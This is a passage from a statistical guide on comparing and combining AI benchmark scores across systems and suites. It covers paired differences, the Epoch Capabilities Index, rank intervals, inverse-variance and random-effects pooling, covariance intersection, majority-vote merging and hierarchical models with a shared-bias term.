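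Readers often have only the two published scores. Wang found that when each system answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is roughly the standard error of a single score. In the example above, this rule gives 3.1 points, while the correct figure is 3.4. The rule is good enough for a first estimate, but it can be inaccurate for unusual pairs of systems.

The covariance depends on which two systems are compared, so in general a leaderboard can't give each system a single error bar that works for every comparison. Two versions of the same system may agree on nearly every question, while a third system succeeds on quite different ones. A 3-point gap between the two versions could then be distinguishable from noise when the same gap with the third system is not. Wang recommends that leaderboards publish the noise for every pair of systems, or at least the question-level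 results.

If the questions come in groups, the analyst should cluster the differences by group. Pairing also does not account for any advantage one system gets from the particular prompt or scaffold.

### What overlapping intervals mean

If two independent 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, so a small overlap doesn't show that two systems are equally good. The p-value is this low because the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors.

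If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the scores are 7.8 points apart when their 95% confidence intervals just touch. But the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, so a gap of 5.5 points is enough for p = 0.05. At that gap, the intervals overlap by 29% of their length.

The p-value for two touching intervals is higher when their widths differ. It is about 0.013 if one interval is three times as wide as the other, and it approaches 0.05 as the narrower one's width approaches zero. Pairing the data lowers the p-value. Wang's rule of thumb implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two systems with similar scores, which would give touching intervals a p-value of about 0.0001. At that correlation, the intervals could overlap by half their width before p reached 0.05.

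If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between the results is significant at the 5% level, accounting only for sampling noise. If they overlap, the difference may still be significant, so the reader should calculate the interval for the difference. A publisher who wants readers to compare error bars by eye could print 83% intervals, which extend about 1.39 standard errors either side of the estimate. Two independent 83% intervals of equal width just touch when the difference has p = 0.05.

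This covers one comparison chosen in advance. Someone who looks through all 45 pairs among ten equally good systems should expect a couple of differences with p below 0.05.

### One AI system on two suites

If a system scores 75% on one suite and 60% on another, the obvious explanation is that the second suite is harder. The 15-point difference is not evidence of anything about the system, so testing it for statistical significance would be pointless.

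Comparing two intervals makes sense if both are meant to estimate the same quantity. In the first section's example, Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond and Epoch got 55%. Both used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. If Anthropic ran the test once and half the variance of an answer comes from randomness between runs, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 10-point gap is four times that, which supports Epoch's belief that the settings differed.

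Estimates of success in real use also share a target. The company's budget in the previous section gave 70% from suite A and 55% from suite C, with total errors of 8.8 and 8.9 points. If the errors are independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of 12.5 points, so the suites are consistent. But both estimates probably miss some of the same features of real use, and such shared errors partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, though not when the two are averaged. If the two gap errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 9.7 points, and the disagreement looks a little more serious.

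### Linking two suites

Comparison is hardest when system P took only suite 1 and system Q took only suite 2. If P scored 75% and Q scored 60%, P may be better or suite 1 may be easier, and we can't tell which from these two results.

Other systems that took both suites can. Suppose three of them scored as follows:

| Shared system | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 50% | 0.85 |
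| Y | 80% | 56% | 1.15 |
| Z | 60% | 44% | 0.65 |

Log-odds are more suitable than percentage points because they have no ceiling. Suite 2 is harder by 0.88 log-odds on average. Subtracting this from P's log-odds of 1.10 gives 0.22, or an expected score of 55% on suite 2. Q's 60% is slightly better than that, although P had the higher published score.

But the three differences vary, and P may depart from the average as much as they do. The 95% prediction interval for P's score on suite 2 runs from 26% to 81%, so the comparison is nearly useless. With 20 shared systems and the same spread, the interval would run from 42% to 68%. Most of the remaining width comes from how much the difference between the suites varies from system to system, and testing P on more questions from suite 1 wouldn't remove it.

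Shared questions are another way to link the two suites. If 50 questions appear in both, the analyst can compare P and Q on those 50 with a paired analysis, or use them to put the difficulty of all the other questions on one scale. Both suites must run the shared questions in the same way. If Q was trained on the answers, the analyst will conclude that Q is more capable than it is.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

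Epoch AI links dozens of benchmarks through AI systems that were tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to continuously updated data. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the index as a way to track progress over longer periods. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this because systems usually reach the top of them within one to three years.

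An older version of the data, published by Epoch AI, shows how the links work. LLaMA-13B scored 21% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which indicates that the second test is much harder, so GPT-5 must be far ahead of LLaMA-13B. That version included 1,123 results for 147 systems on 39 benchmarks, at most a fifth of the possible pairings of system and benchmark.

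Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current statistical model. Each AI system m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

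| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Going from ECI 145 to 150 adds 10 points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, so a difference in ECI doesn't convert to a fixed number of percentage points.

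Actual scores scatter around the expected ones. Epoch gives each benchmark its own noise level, σ, and sets the standard deviation of a score to 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. If σ is 5 percentage points, the standard deviation is 5 points at an expected score of 50%, 3 at 90% and 1 at 99%.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together. It leaves out any system with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The method is Bayesian, so it produces thousands of sets of plausible values. A system's published ECI is its average over these sets, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

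### Two anchors without error bars

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch shifts and stretches every set of values to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. These two systems have no intervals because their scores are fixed, but Epoch doesn't know their capabilities any better than it knows other systems'. With different anchors, both would have intervals.

Values that Epoch AI published in September 2026, before it adopted the Bayesian method, follow the same convention:

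| AI system | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | none | – |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | none | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

The intervals are narrow close to GPT-5 and wider further away, partly because an error in an anchor stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If the benchmarks overstate GPT-5's capability by 1 point, the distance between the anchors is 21 points instead of 20, and Epoch shrinks it back to 20. A system that belongs at 162 then appears at about 160.5, and one that belongs at 160 appears at about 158.6. Both are about 1.5 points too low, but the difference between them is 1.9, close to the true 2.

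Comparing a system with an anchor is simple. For example, the interval for GPT-5.1 contains 150, the score of the anchor GPT-5, so the data don't show whether GPT-5.1 is better or worse. When neither system is an anchor, their separate intervals can exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference between them, because they include errors that both systems share. Suppose two systems are 2 points apart and each has a 90% interval of ±3. The probability that the higher-scoring system is better is 78% if their errors are independent and 92% if their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

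The sets of plausible values include the correlation, which the printed intervals leave out, so an analyst can count the share of sets in which one system is ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026, written with Emilia Álvarez) lists direct comparison of systems and better-justified uncertainty among the advantages of the new method.

### Which errors the noise term absorbs

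A score that is a little too high or too low for no consistent reason adds to the benchmark's estimated noise, and wider intervals follow. Consistent errors go elsewhere:

| Error | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Run noise | The noise term |
| Set-ups that favour different systems haphazardly | The noise term |
| Questions that happened to be easy for every system | The benchmark's difficulty, with little effect on comparisons |
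| A developer that always tests its own systems with a better scaffold | The capability of that developer's systems |
| Training on material that resembles the benchmarks | The capability of the systems trained on it |
| A deployment gap common to all benchmarks | Nowhere |

The concern in the fourth row is realistic because Epoch AI combines its own test results with scores from benchmark creators and AI developers. It lists infrastructure for like-for-like benchmark scores as work still to be done.

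No amount of benchmark data can reveal the error in the last row. Suppose every system performs in real use as if it were 10 points less capable than on the benchmarks. The benchmark scores would be unchanged, and so would every estimated capability, noise level and interval. Even if Epoch learned of the gap and subtracted 10 points from every system, resetting the anchors to 130 and 150 would add the points back. The index can still rank systems correctly if the gap is the same for all of them. But if a reader converts ECI 150 into "72% on ARC-AGI", the result is an expected test score, and the interval around it doesn't account for the gap between benchmarks and real use.

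The intervals also depend on treating the errors in different scores as independent. Suppose a system has eight scores, each of which estimates its capability with a standard error of 2 points. Treating the errors as independent gives a combined standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct figure is 1.2 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because most of the benchmarks test mathematics and the system is unusually good at it.

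### Why saturation widens the interval

When a system scores close to 100%, a large improvement in capability barely changes its score. Dividing the standard deviation of the score by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate standard error of the capability that a single score implies:

standard error of capability = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

With σ at 5 percentage points and the two slopes from before:

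| Expected score | Standard deviation of the score | Standard error in ECI points, slope 0.21 | Standard error in ECI points, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 4.8 | 12.6 |

As a score rises from 50% to 99%, its error bar becomes about five times shorter, while the uncertainty about capability grows about fivefold. A reader who compares suites by the length of their published error bars would therefore prefer the saturated suite, even though it is less informative about capability. The formula is only a rough guide near 0% and 100%, where the interval becomes lopsided. For example, a score of 99% rules out low capability but hardly limits how high capability could be.

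The same problem weakens the links between tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini scored 92% and 91% on GSM8K but 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. With a slope of 0.2 on OTIS Mock AIME, which roughly fits the stronger systems' scores, the gap between 1% and 7% corresponds to about 10 ECI points. The estimated distance between the two tests therefore depends heavily on the few OTIS questions these two systems answered correctly.

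The formula can never produce a perfect score, so Epoch replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of replacement value affects the index. This is plausible because, on ARC-AGI's curve, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178, and 99% to about 167. Scores on other benchmarks limit how far the estimate rises, but the effect can still be large. If σ is 5 points and the expected score is 95%, a recorded score of 99.9% is almost 4,000 times less likely than one of 99% under Epoch's noise distribution, so raising the system's estimated capability can greatly improve the fit.

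The rule also doesn't account for the number of questions in the test. If a system answers 40 out of 40 questions correctly, the Wilson interval for its success rate starts at 91%, and the data don't support 99.9% over 97%. A better statistical model would use the number of correct answers directly, where publishers provide it.

### Does one scale fit?

The index assumes that a single number describes each system's capability. If so, two systems with the same ECI should get similar scores on every benchmark. The older Epoch AI data allow a quick check on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. These pairs have nearly equal ECI values:

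| Anthropic system | ECI | FrontierMath | OpenAI system | ECI | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | 3% | GPT-5 nano | 139.2 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.6 | 7% | o3-mini | 140.5 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 10% | GPT-5 mini | 142.0 | 19% |

The OpenAI system does better each time. Some of the differences could be sampling noise, and the developer doesn't fully explain them, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 10% with an ECI of 144. Still, comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini on FrontierMath would give a different result from comparing them on OTIS Mock AIME, where both scored 78%.

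A 2026 re-analysis tested the assumption more thoroughly by giving each system four abilities instead of one. These roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The re-analysis also included human results, which fit a single scale badly because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version.

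The analysis didn't settle which abilities should replace the single one. Only 6% of the possible pairings had a score. Repeated fits found different sets of abilities until the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four out of ten fits placed the human groups and some older or smaller AI systems differently. The evidence against a single ability is therefore stronger than the evidence for these four abilities.

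A comparison across suites can depend on which tests each system took. Suppose P's capability is 160 in mathematics and 150 in agent tasks, and Q's is the reverse. If four-fifths of both systems' benchmarks test mathematics, P scores about 158 and Q about 152. If most test agent tasks instead, Q scores higher. If four-fifths of P's benchmarks test mathematics and four-fifths of Q's test agent tasks, both score about 158 and appear equally good at everything. Adding more benchmarks in the same proportions would narrow the intervals without correcting any of these results.

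A single index is reasonable for tracking broad trends and comparing systems that are far apart. When two systems are within a few points of each other on the index, their scores on benchmarks close to the intended use are better evidence.

### Comparing ranks instead of scores

A reader can avoid the need for a common scale by comparing systems' ranks instead of their scores. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives an interval for a system's rank on each task, then combines these into an interval for its rank on a new task.

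A paired test compares each system with every other on a single task. Holm's procedure then requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. If a system is significantly better than two of its four rivals and significantly worse than one, it must be in second or third place.

In the second step, they sort the lower ends of a system's rank intervals across tasks, do the same with the upper ends, and discard a share of the extremes. The resulting prediction interval contains the system's rank on a new task with at least a stated probability, if the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. This requires no assumption about how scores on different tasks are related.

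They applied the method to 15 AI systems on MMLU, treating each of its 57 subjects as a task. In high-school macroeconomics, the systems formed distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the test could not separate any of them, so any of the 15 could have held any rank. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini also found that rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects.

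Neuhof and Benjamini's guarantee for new tasks was weak. They used 47 subjects to predict the other 10 and discarded the 11 most extreme values at each end, which guarantees only 45% coverage. For a 90% guarantee, with the allowed 10% error split evenly between the two steps, they could not have discarded any values. The interval would have run from the lowest to the highest rank that was plausible on any of the 47 subjects. Even that interval requires at least 39 tasks, so two suites are far too few for a prediction interval, and a reader can only put their task-level rank intervals side by side.

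The usual bootstrap is a poor substitute for Holm's method here. In simulations with systems of exactly equal ability, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals. The bootstrap treats chance differences between equal systems as evidence of their order.

Ranking requires running the same systems on every task, so ranks can't be used to compare P and Q if each was run on only one suite. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and a system can drop from second place to fifth without getting worse if a developer releases three better ones. Neuhof and Benjamini advise publishing the scores alongside the ranks.

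### When not to compare two intervals

- The target quantities differ. A run-to-run interval from one suite and an interval for similar questions from another can't go into the same calculation, and neither can a success rate and a time horizon. The reader should ask for question-level results and recompute one of them.
- The suites have no systems and no questions in common. Running one system on the other suite is usually cheaper than building a link, and it allows a paired comparison.
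- The only shared systems scored close to 0% or 100% on one of the suites.
- Each developer chose the set-up for its own system, and the reader wants to know about the systems themselves. A customer who would buy each system with its developer's scaffold can still compare the two packages.
- The suites test different skills, and the systems have different strengths.
- One result is a limit. METR's figure of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol has no upper end, so subtracting another system's horizon from it gives only a lower limit on the difference.

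## Combining results from several suites

The company that drew up the uncertainty budget has three estimates of how often one AI system would succeed at the company's work: 70% from suite A, 62% from suite B and 55% from suite C. It wants to combine them into one estimate with one interval, and hopes the result will be more precise than the estimate from any one suite.

### Four conditions for pooling

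The estimates must have the same target quantity, just as they must for a comparison.

Results must be on the same scale before they can be combined, and the choice of scale can change the combined estimate. Time horizons of 3 and 12 hours average 7.5 hours on the ordinary scale and 6 hours on the log scale. The log scale is the better choice when estimates tend to be off by a factor, such as 2, rather than by a fixed number of hours.

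Each estimate's error must include every source that matters, so the company filled in a row for the deployment gap even where it had to guess.

Finally, the company must know how the errors in different suites are correlated, or at least have an upper bound on the correlation.

The three suites meet the first two conditions because the company has converted every score to an estimate of success in real use, in percentage points. They nearly meet the third, although nobody has estimated the effect of suite B's prompt. Most of the problems come from the fourth condition.

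### Weighting by precision

Suppose two estimates have independent errors and neither is too high or too low on average. Their standard errors are s₁ and s₂, and the analyst gives them weights w and 1 − w. The variance of the weighted average is:

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

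Inverse-variance weighting averages any number of estimates, weighting each in proportion to 1 divided by its squared standard error. The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of these reciprocals. For example, two estimates with standard errors of 1 and 2 points get 80% and 20% of the weight, and their average has a standard error of 0.89 points.

Inverse-variance weighting takes the reported standard errors as given. Suppose two suites are identical, each with 2.3 points of sampling noise and 8 points of uncertainty about the deployment gap. One publisher reports only the 2.3, and the other reports the total of 8.3. The first suite then gets 93% of the weight, so a publisher can gain influence over the pooled result by accounting for less of the uncertainty.

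Inverse-variance weighting also overweights very high scores. On 100 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points for a score of 95% and 4.6 points for a score of 70%, so the 95% score gets more than four times the weight. If a system succeeds on all 20 tasks in a small suite, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and that suite gets all the weight.

### Pooling the three suites

The published half-widths are 4.5, 6 and 15 points, but they are not all 95% half-widths. If the company treats them as if they were, inverse-variance weighting gives 66.5% ± 3.5. Suite A, whose publisher allowed only for sampling noise, gets 61% of the weight. If suite A had 40,000 questions instead of 400, it would get over 99% of the weight and the result would be about 69.9% ± 0.4, even though the extra questions would be no more like the company's own work.

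The complete entries in the budget give totals of 8.8, 8.5 and 8.9 points. Using these totals, each suite gets about a third of the weight, and the combined result is 62.4% ± 9.9.

This still assumes that the errors are independent. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the general formula for a weighted sum:

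variance = sum of w² × variance of each result + 2 × sum of w × w′ × covariance of each pair

They point out that when the results are positively correlated, a calculation that assumes independence gives a variance that is too small.

The three suites probably have part of the gap error in common. Suppose it is fully shared, so that if one suite overstates success in real use by one standard uncertainty, the others do too. The gap entries then add up before the company squares them:

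variance = sum of w² × (sampling² + choices²) + (sum of w × gap)² = 8.1 + 7.2² = 59.7

The standard error is 7.7 points, and the result is 62.4% ± 15.1. Pooling has reduced the sampling and choice errors but not the gap, so even with an unlimited number of suites like these, the half-width would not fall below about 14 points.

| Errors entered | Relation between suites | Result | Chance that the rate is above 60% |
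|---|---|---|---|
| Published half-widths | independent | 66.5 ± 3.5 | over 99.9% |
| Complete totals | independent | 62.4 ± 9.9 | 68% |
| Complete totals | gap errors correlated at 0.5 | 62.4 ± 12.8 | 64% |
| Complete totals | gap error fully shared | 62.4 ± 15.1 | 62% |

The last column treats each interval as a bell-shaped distribution. If the company needs a success rate of at least 60% to break even, the purchase looks safe based on the published bars, but with the complete entries the chance of breaking even is only slightly above 50%.

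If the last row of the table is right, the interval 66.5 ± 3.5 would contain the true rate only about 34% of the time, and 62.4 ± 9.9 would contain it about 80% of the time.

The company could also recalculate the weights to suit the shared gap, but the result, 62.0 ± 15.0, is too small an improvement to justify the effort. It is more useful to ask whether the gap should shift the estimate. The 55% from suite C already has an average gap of 5 points subtracted, but the estimates from suites A and B do not. If the company believes the same gap applies to all three, it should subtract 5 points from the other two as well, which lowers the pooled estimate from 62.4% to 59.0%.

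### Suites that overlap

Suppose a fourth suite is a renamed copy of suite A, with the same questions and answers. If the company pools all four as if they were independent, the estimate rises from 62.4 to 64.2 and the interval narrows from ±9.9 to ±8.6, even though the copy adds no new evidence.

Exact copies are rare, but many benchmarks borrow questions or test much the same skill. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how such overlap affects rankings. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 configurations of AI systems on 148 benchmarks, and ranked the configurations by fitted ability. When all benchmarks had equal weight, adding complete copies of some of them moved each configuration by 1.95 places on average. Lin and Lin's alternative, which gives less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions closely resemble those of many others,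 reduced the movement to 0.63 places.

The method underweighted some results when systems had scores on different benchmarks. If five similar benchmarks share one unit of weight and a system has a score on only one of them, its result for the group counts for a fifth of what it should. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating each system's weights from only the benchmarks on which it has scores.

The new weights did not predict a system's ranking on left-out benchmarks noticeably better than equal weights, but they prevent anyone from changing a ranking much by listing the same test several times. Similar descriptions are also weak evidence that two tests share errors, since two coding tests may have different graders and a coding test may have the same grader as a law test. The company's record of which errors its suites share is a better guide for pooling.

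### Random-effects pooling

The company had to guess some of its entries, but medical researchers use a method called random-effects meta-analysis to estimate part of the error from the results themselves. When they pool trials of a drug, they expect its true effect to differ between hospitals and groups of patients, so they treat the true effects as draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For AI tests, μ is the average success rate over suites of this kind, and τ measures how much the true rates differ from suite to suite.

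The method begins with Cochran's Q, which compares the spread of the results with the spread that sampling noise alone would cause:

Q = sum of (result − pooled mean)² / s²

Here s is each suite's standard error, and the pooled mean uses inverse-variance weights. For K suites that all have the same true rate, Q should be about K − 1. A common estimate of τ² is:

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁), or zero if this is negative

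S₁ is the sum of the weights 1/s² and S₂ is the sum of their squares. The analyst then adds τ² to each suite's squared standard error and recalculates the weights.

For the company's suites, the right inputs are the test scores of 70, 62 and 60, with sampling errors of 2.3, 4.9 and 3.5 points. Entering the full totals would count the differences between suites twice. Q is 6.7, well above the expected 2, and the estimate of τ is 5.2 points. Suite A's share of the weight falls from 60% to 41%, because extra questions in one suite provide no information about how much suites differ. The average over suites is 64.6% ± 7.1.

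Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the estimate of τ as exact. The Hartung–Knapp method, which many medical researchers use to correct for this, gives ± 13.8.

### The average suite and the next one

An interval for the average does not show how the system will do in a new setting. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) gives two medical examples. Six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure suggested a benefit on average, but every prediction interval calculated for a future trial included the possibility of no benefit. Six comparisons of anti-clotting drugs also showed a benefit on average, and their prediction intervals excluded that possibility. A doctor at a new hospital could therefore be much more confident in the anti-clotting drugs.

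The usual formula for the prediction interval is:

μ ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from a t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, to allow for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from only a few results. Three suites leave one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7. The company's prediction interval is therefore 64.6% ± 80 percentage points, or from −16% to 145%, which includes every possible success rate.

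More suites would help quickly at first. The table assumes that further suites have the same spread and similar sampling errors:

| Number of suites | 95% half-width for the average | 95% half-width for a new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 80 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| unlimited | 0 | 10.2 |

As more suites are added, the interval for the average shrinks towards zero, but the interval for a new suite levels off at about 10 points because suites really differ.

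*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pooled 20 studies of AI systems that detect sentiment in text and found an average accuracy of 80%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 85%. It attributed about 71% of the variation to differences between studies. If the studies were weighted about equally, the width of the interval implies that their results had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The interval is therefore far too narrow to use as a forecast of accuracy on one's own data.

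The formula works poorly with few studies even when its multiplier is large. If a few results happen to be close together, the estimate of τ is near zero and the prediction interval omits real variation. In simulations, *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that the usual interval could contain the new result much less often than it should. A paper on a software package for these intervals, *pimeta* (2021), cites simulations in which the interval was accurate only with more than 25 studies and at least moderate differences between them.

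Noma and Schwarzer's own method draws many plausible values of τ from the distribution of Q, then draws an average and a new result for each value. In their simulations, which began at four studies, this brought coverage close to 95% or slightly above, with somewhat wider intervals. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reports that its intervals typically reach the stated coverage with more than three studies. These methods are therefore not well supported for a company with only two or three suites. For the company's three suites, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to about 33 points, so the data hardly limit how different the next suite could be.

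The prediction applies to another benchmark drawn from the same population, so it does not cover a company's own daily work. Random-effects pooling can detect errors that differ between suites, but not an error they all share. If all three suites overstated success in real use by 10 points, the differences between their scores would not change, so Q and τ would stay the same.

### Rules for unknown dependence

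The company doesn't know how strongly its suites' errors are related, but it can work out the worst case. The standard deviation of a weighted average is largest when the errors are perfectly correlated, and it then equals the weighted mean of the separate standard deviations. That mean can't be smaller than the smallest of them, so without some knowledge of the correlation, averaging isn't guaranteed to be more precise than using the best single suite. For the company's suites, the weighted mean of the standard deviations is 8.7 points, slightly more than suite B's 8.5, and the worst-case result is 62.4% ± 17.1.

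Engineers meet the same problem when several robots estimate the position of one object. The robots may have used the same map, so their errors may be related in ways that nobody has recorded. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), warns that combining such estimates as if they were independent makes the result overconfident. The standard remedy is covariance intersection, which *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) credits to Uhlmann and Julier. It averages the precisions (1 divided by the variance) instead of adding them:

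1/variance = ω/variance₁ + (1 − ω)/variance₂

The analyst can choose any ω between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, no better than either estimate alone. If the variances differ and there is only one quantity to estimate, the best choice is to put all the weight on the more precise estimate. Covariance intersection is more useful for estimating several quantities at once, such as position and speed, because each estimate may be more precise for a different quantity.

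An analyst usually knows something about the errors. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (2024) describes a version of covariance intersection that divides each error into an independent part and a part with an unknown correlation, which gives tighter limits. The company can do much the same if it is fairly sure that only the gap errors are related. The worst case is that those errors are fully shared, so 62.4% ± 15.1 is wide enough whatever their correlation.

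All these limits hold only if the reported variances are at least as large as the true ones. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. Applying the worst-case rule to the published half-widths gives only ± 5.6, because no rule for correlations can account for an error that a publisher left out.

### Majority vote

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) combines intervals without using standard errors or correlations. Its rule keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals.

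The company's complete intervals are:

- suite A: 52.7% to 87.3%
- suite B: 45.3% to 78.7%
- suite C: 37.5% to 72.5%

Any value between 45.3% and 78.7% lies in at least two of the intervals, so the merged interval is about 45% to 79%. Here it happens to match suite B's interval.

Each 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so the expected number of misses among three intervals is 0.15. The vote excludes the true value only when at least two intervals miss it. If this happened more than 7.5% of the time, the expected number of misses would be above 0.15. The merged interval therefore contains the true value at least 92.5% of the time, however the suites are related. For any number of 95% intervals, the guaranteed coverage is at least 90%.

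Those are worst cases. If the three intervals were independent, the merged interval would contain the true value more than 99% of the time, but inverse-variance weighting would use much more of the information and give an interval only 60% as wide. To guarantee 95% coverage from three suites, an analyst can start from 96.7% intervals, which for the company give a merged interval of about 44% to 80%.

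The merged interval is never wider than the widest original interval. With two suites, "more than half" means both, so the rule keeps the overlap of the two intervals. If they don't overlap, it keeps nothing, but the analyst at least learns that one of the intervals must be wrong.

Gasparin and Ramdas also allow unequal votes, but the analyst has to set the weights before seeing the intervals. Giving more weight to whichever interval turned out narrowest would break the guarantee.

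The vote doesn't correct incomplete intervals either. The published intervals, 65.5% to 74.5%, 56% to 68% and 40% to 70%, merge into a fairly narrow one, 56% to 70%. If the company's budget is right, the published intervals contain the success rate in real use only about 39%, 52% and 91% of the time, so the expected number of misses is 1.18 instead of 0.15, and the guarantee for the merged interval falls from 92.5% to 41%. The guarantee for the complete intervals also depends on the budget, including the figures that the company set by its own judgment.

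### Hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates the suites' success rates and the overall rate together. Like random-effects pooling, it assumes that the suites' rates come from a common distribution, but it also needs a prior for the mean and spread of that distribution. Each suite's estimate moves towards the overall mean, and smaller suites move further. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If the mean is 64.6% and the spread is 5.2 points, suite B's score of 62% on 100 tasks would move to 63.2%, and suite A's 70% on 400 questions to 69.1%.

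The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has published software for hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) demonstrates it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude's estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were over five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall rate midway between the two success rates, with a much wider interval than the plain average would have.

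This corrects a fault, since the number of questions that test writers produced shouldn't decide how much coding matters. But the midway weighting still needs a justification, because the statistical model treats coding and reasoning as interchangeable examples of a wider class of skills, and a software company might reasonably give coding most of the weight.

Hierarchical models can also account for related questions within a suite. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) groups similar prompts before estimating a system's resistance to attacks, and reports 4% to 73% lower average error.

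### Adding a term for shared bias

The equations in *HiBayES* have a term for each domain but none for an error that all the tests share. Luettgau and colleagues write that partial pooling lets an evaluator generalise more confidently to new settings, such as real use. That is fair if real use resembles another domain from the same population, but the test data can't show whether it does. The UK AI Security Institute's summary page for *HiBayES* lists predicting real-world results from automated benchmarks as a possible future use.

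An analyst can write the missing term in:

test score = success rate in real use + shared overstatement + suite effect + sampling error

The scores contain only the sum of the first two terms. A real-use rate of 60% with an overstatement of 5 points predicts exactly the same scores as a rate of 55% with an overstatement of 10, so the data can't favour either. The prior has to decide between them. The table uses the random-effects average of 64.6% for the three suites, with no prior preference about the real-use rate:

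| Prior for the shared overstatement | Success rate in real use, 3 suites | Success rate in real use, 300 suites |
|---|---|---|
| exactly zero | 64.6 ± 7.1 | 64.6 ± 0.7 |
| 0 points, standard deviation 2 | 64.6 ± 8.1 | 64.6 ± 4.0 |
| 5 points, standard deviation 7 | 59.6 ± 15.4 | 59.6 ± 13.7 |
| 10 points, standard deviation 7 | 54.6 ± 15.4 | 54.6 ± 13.7 |

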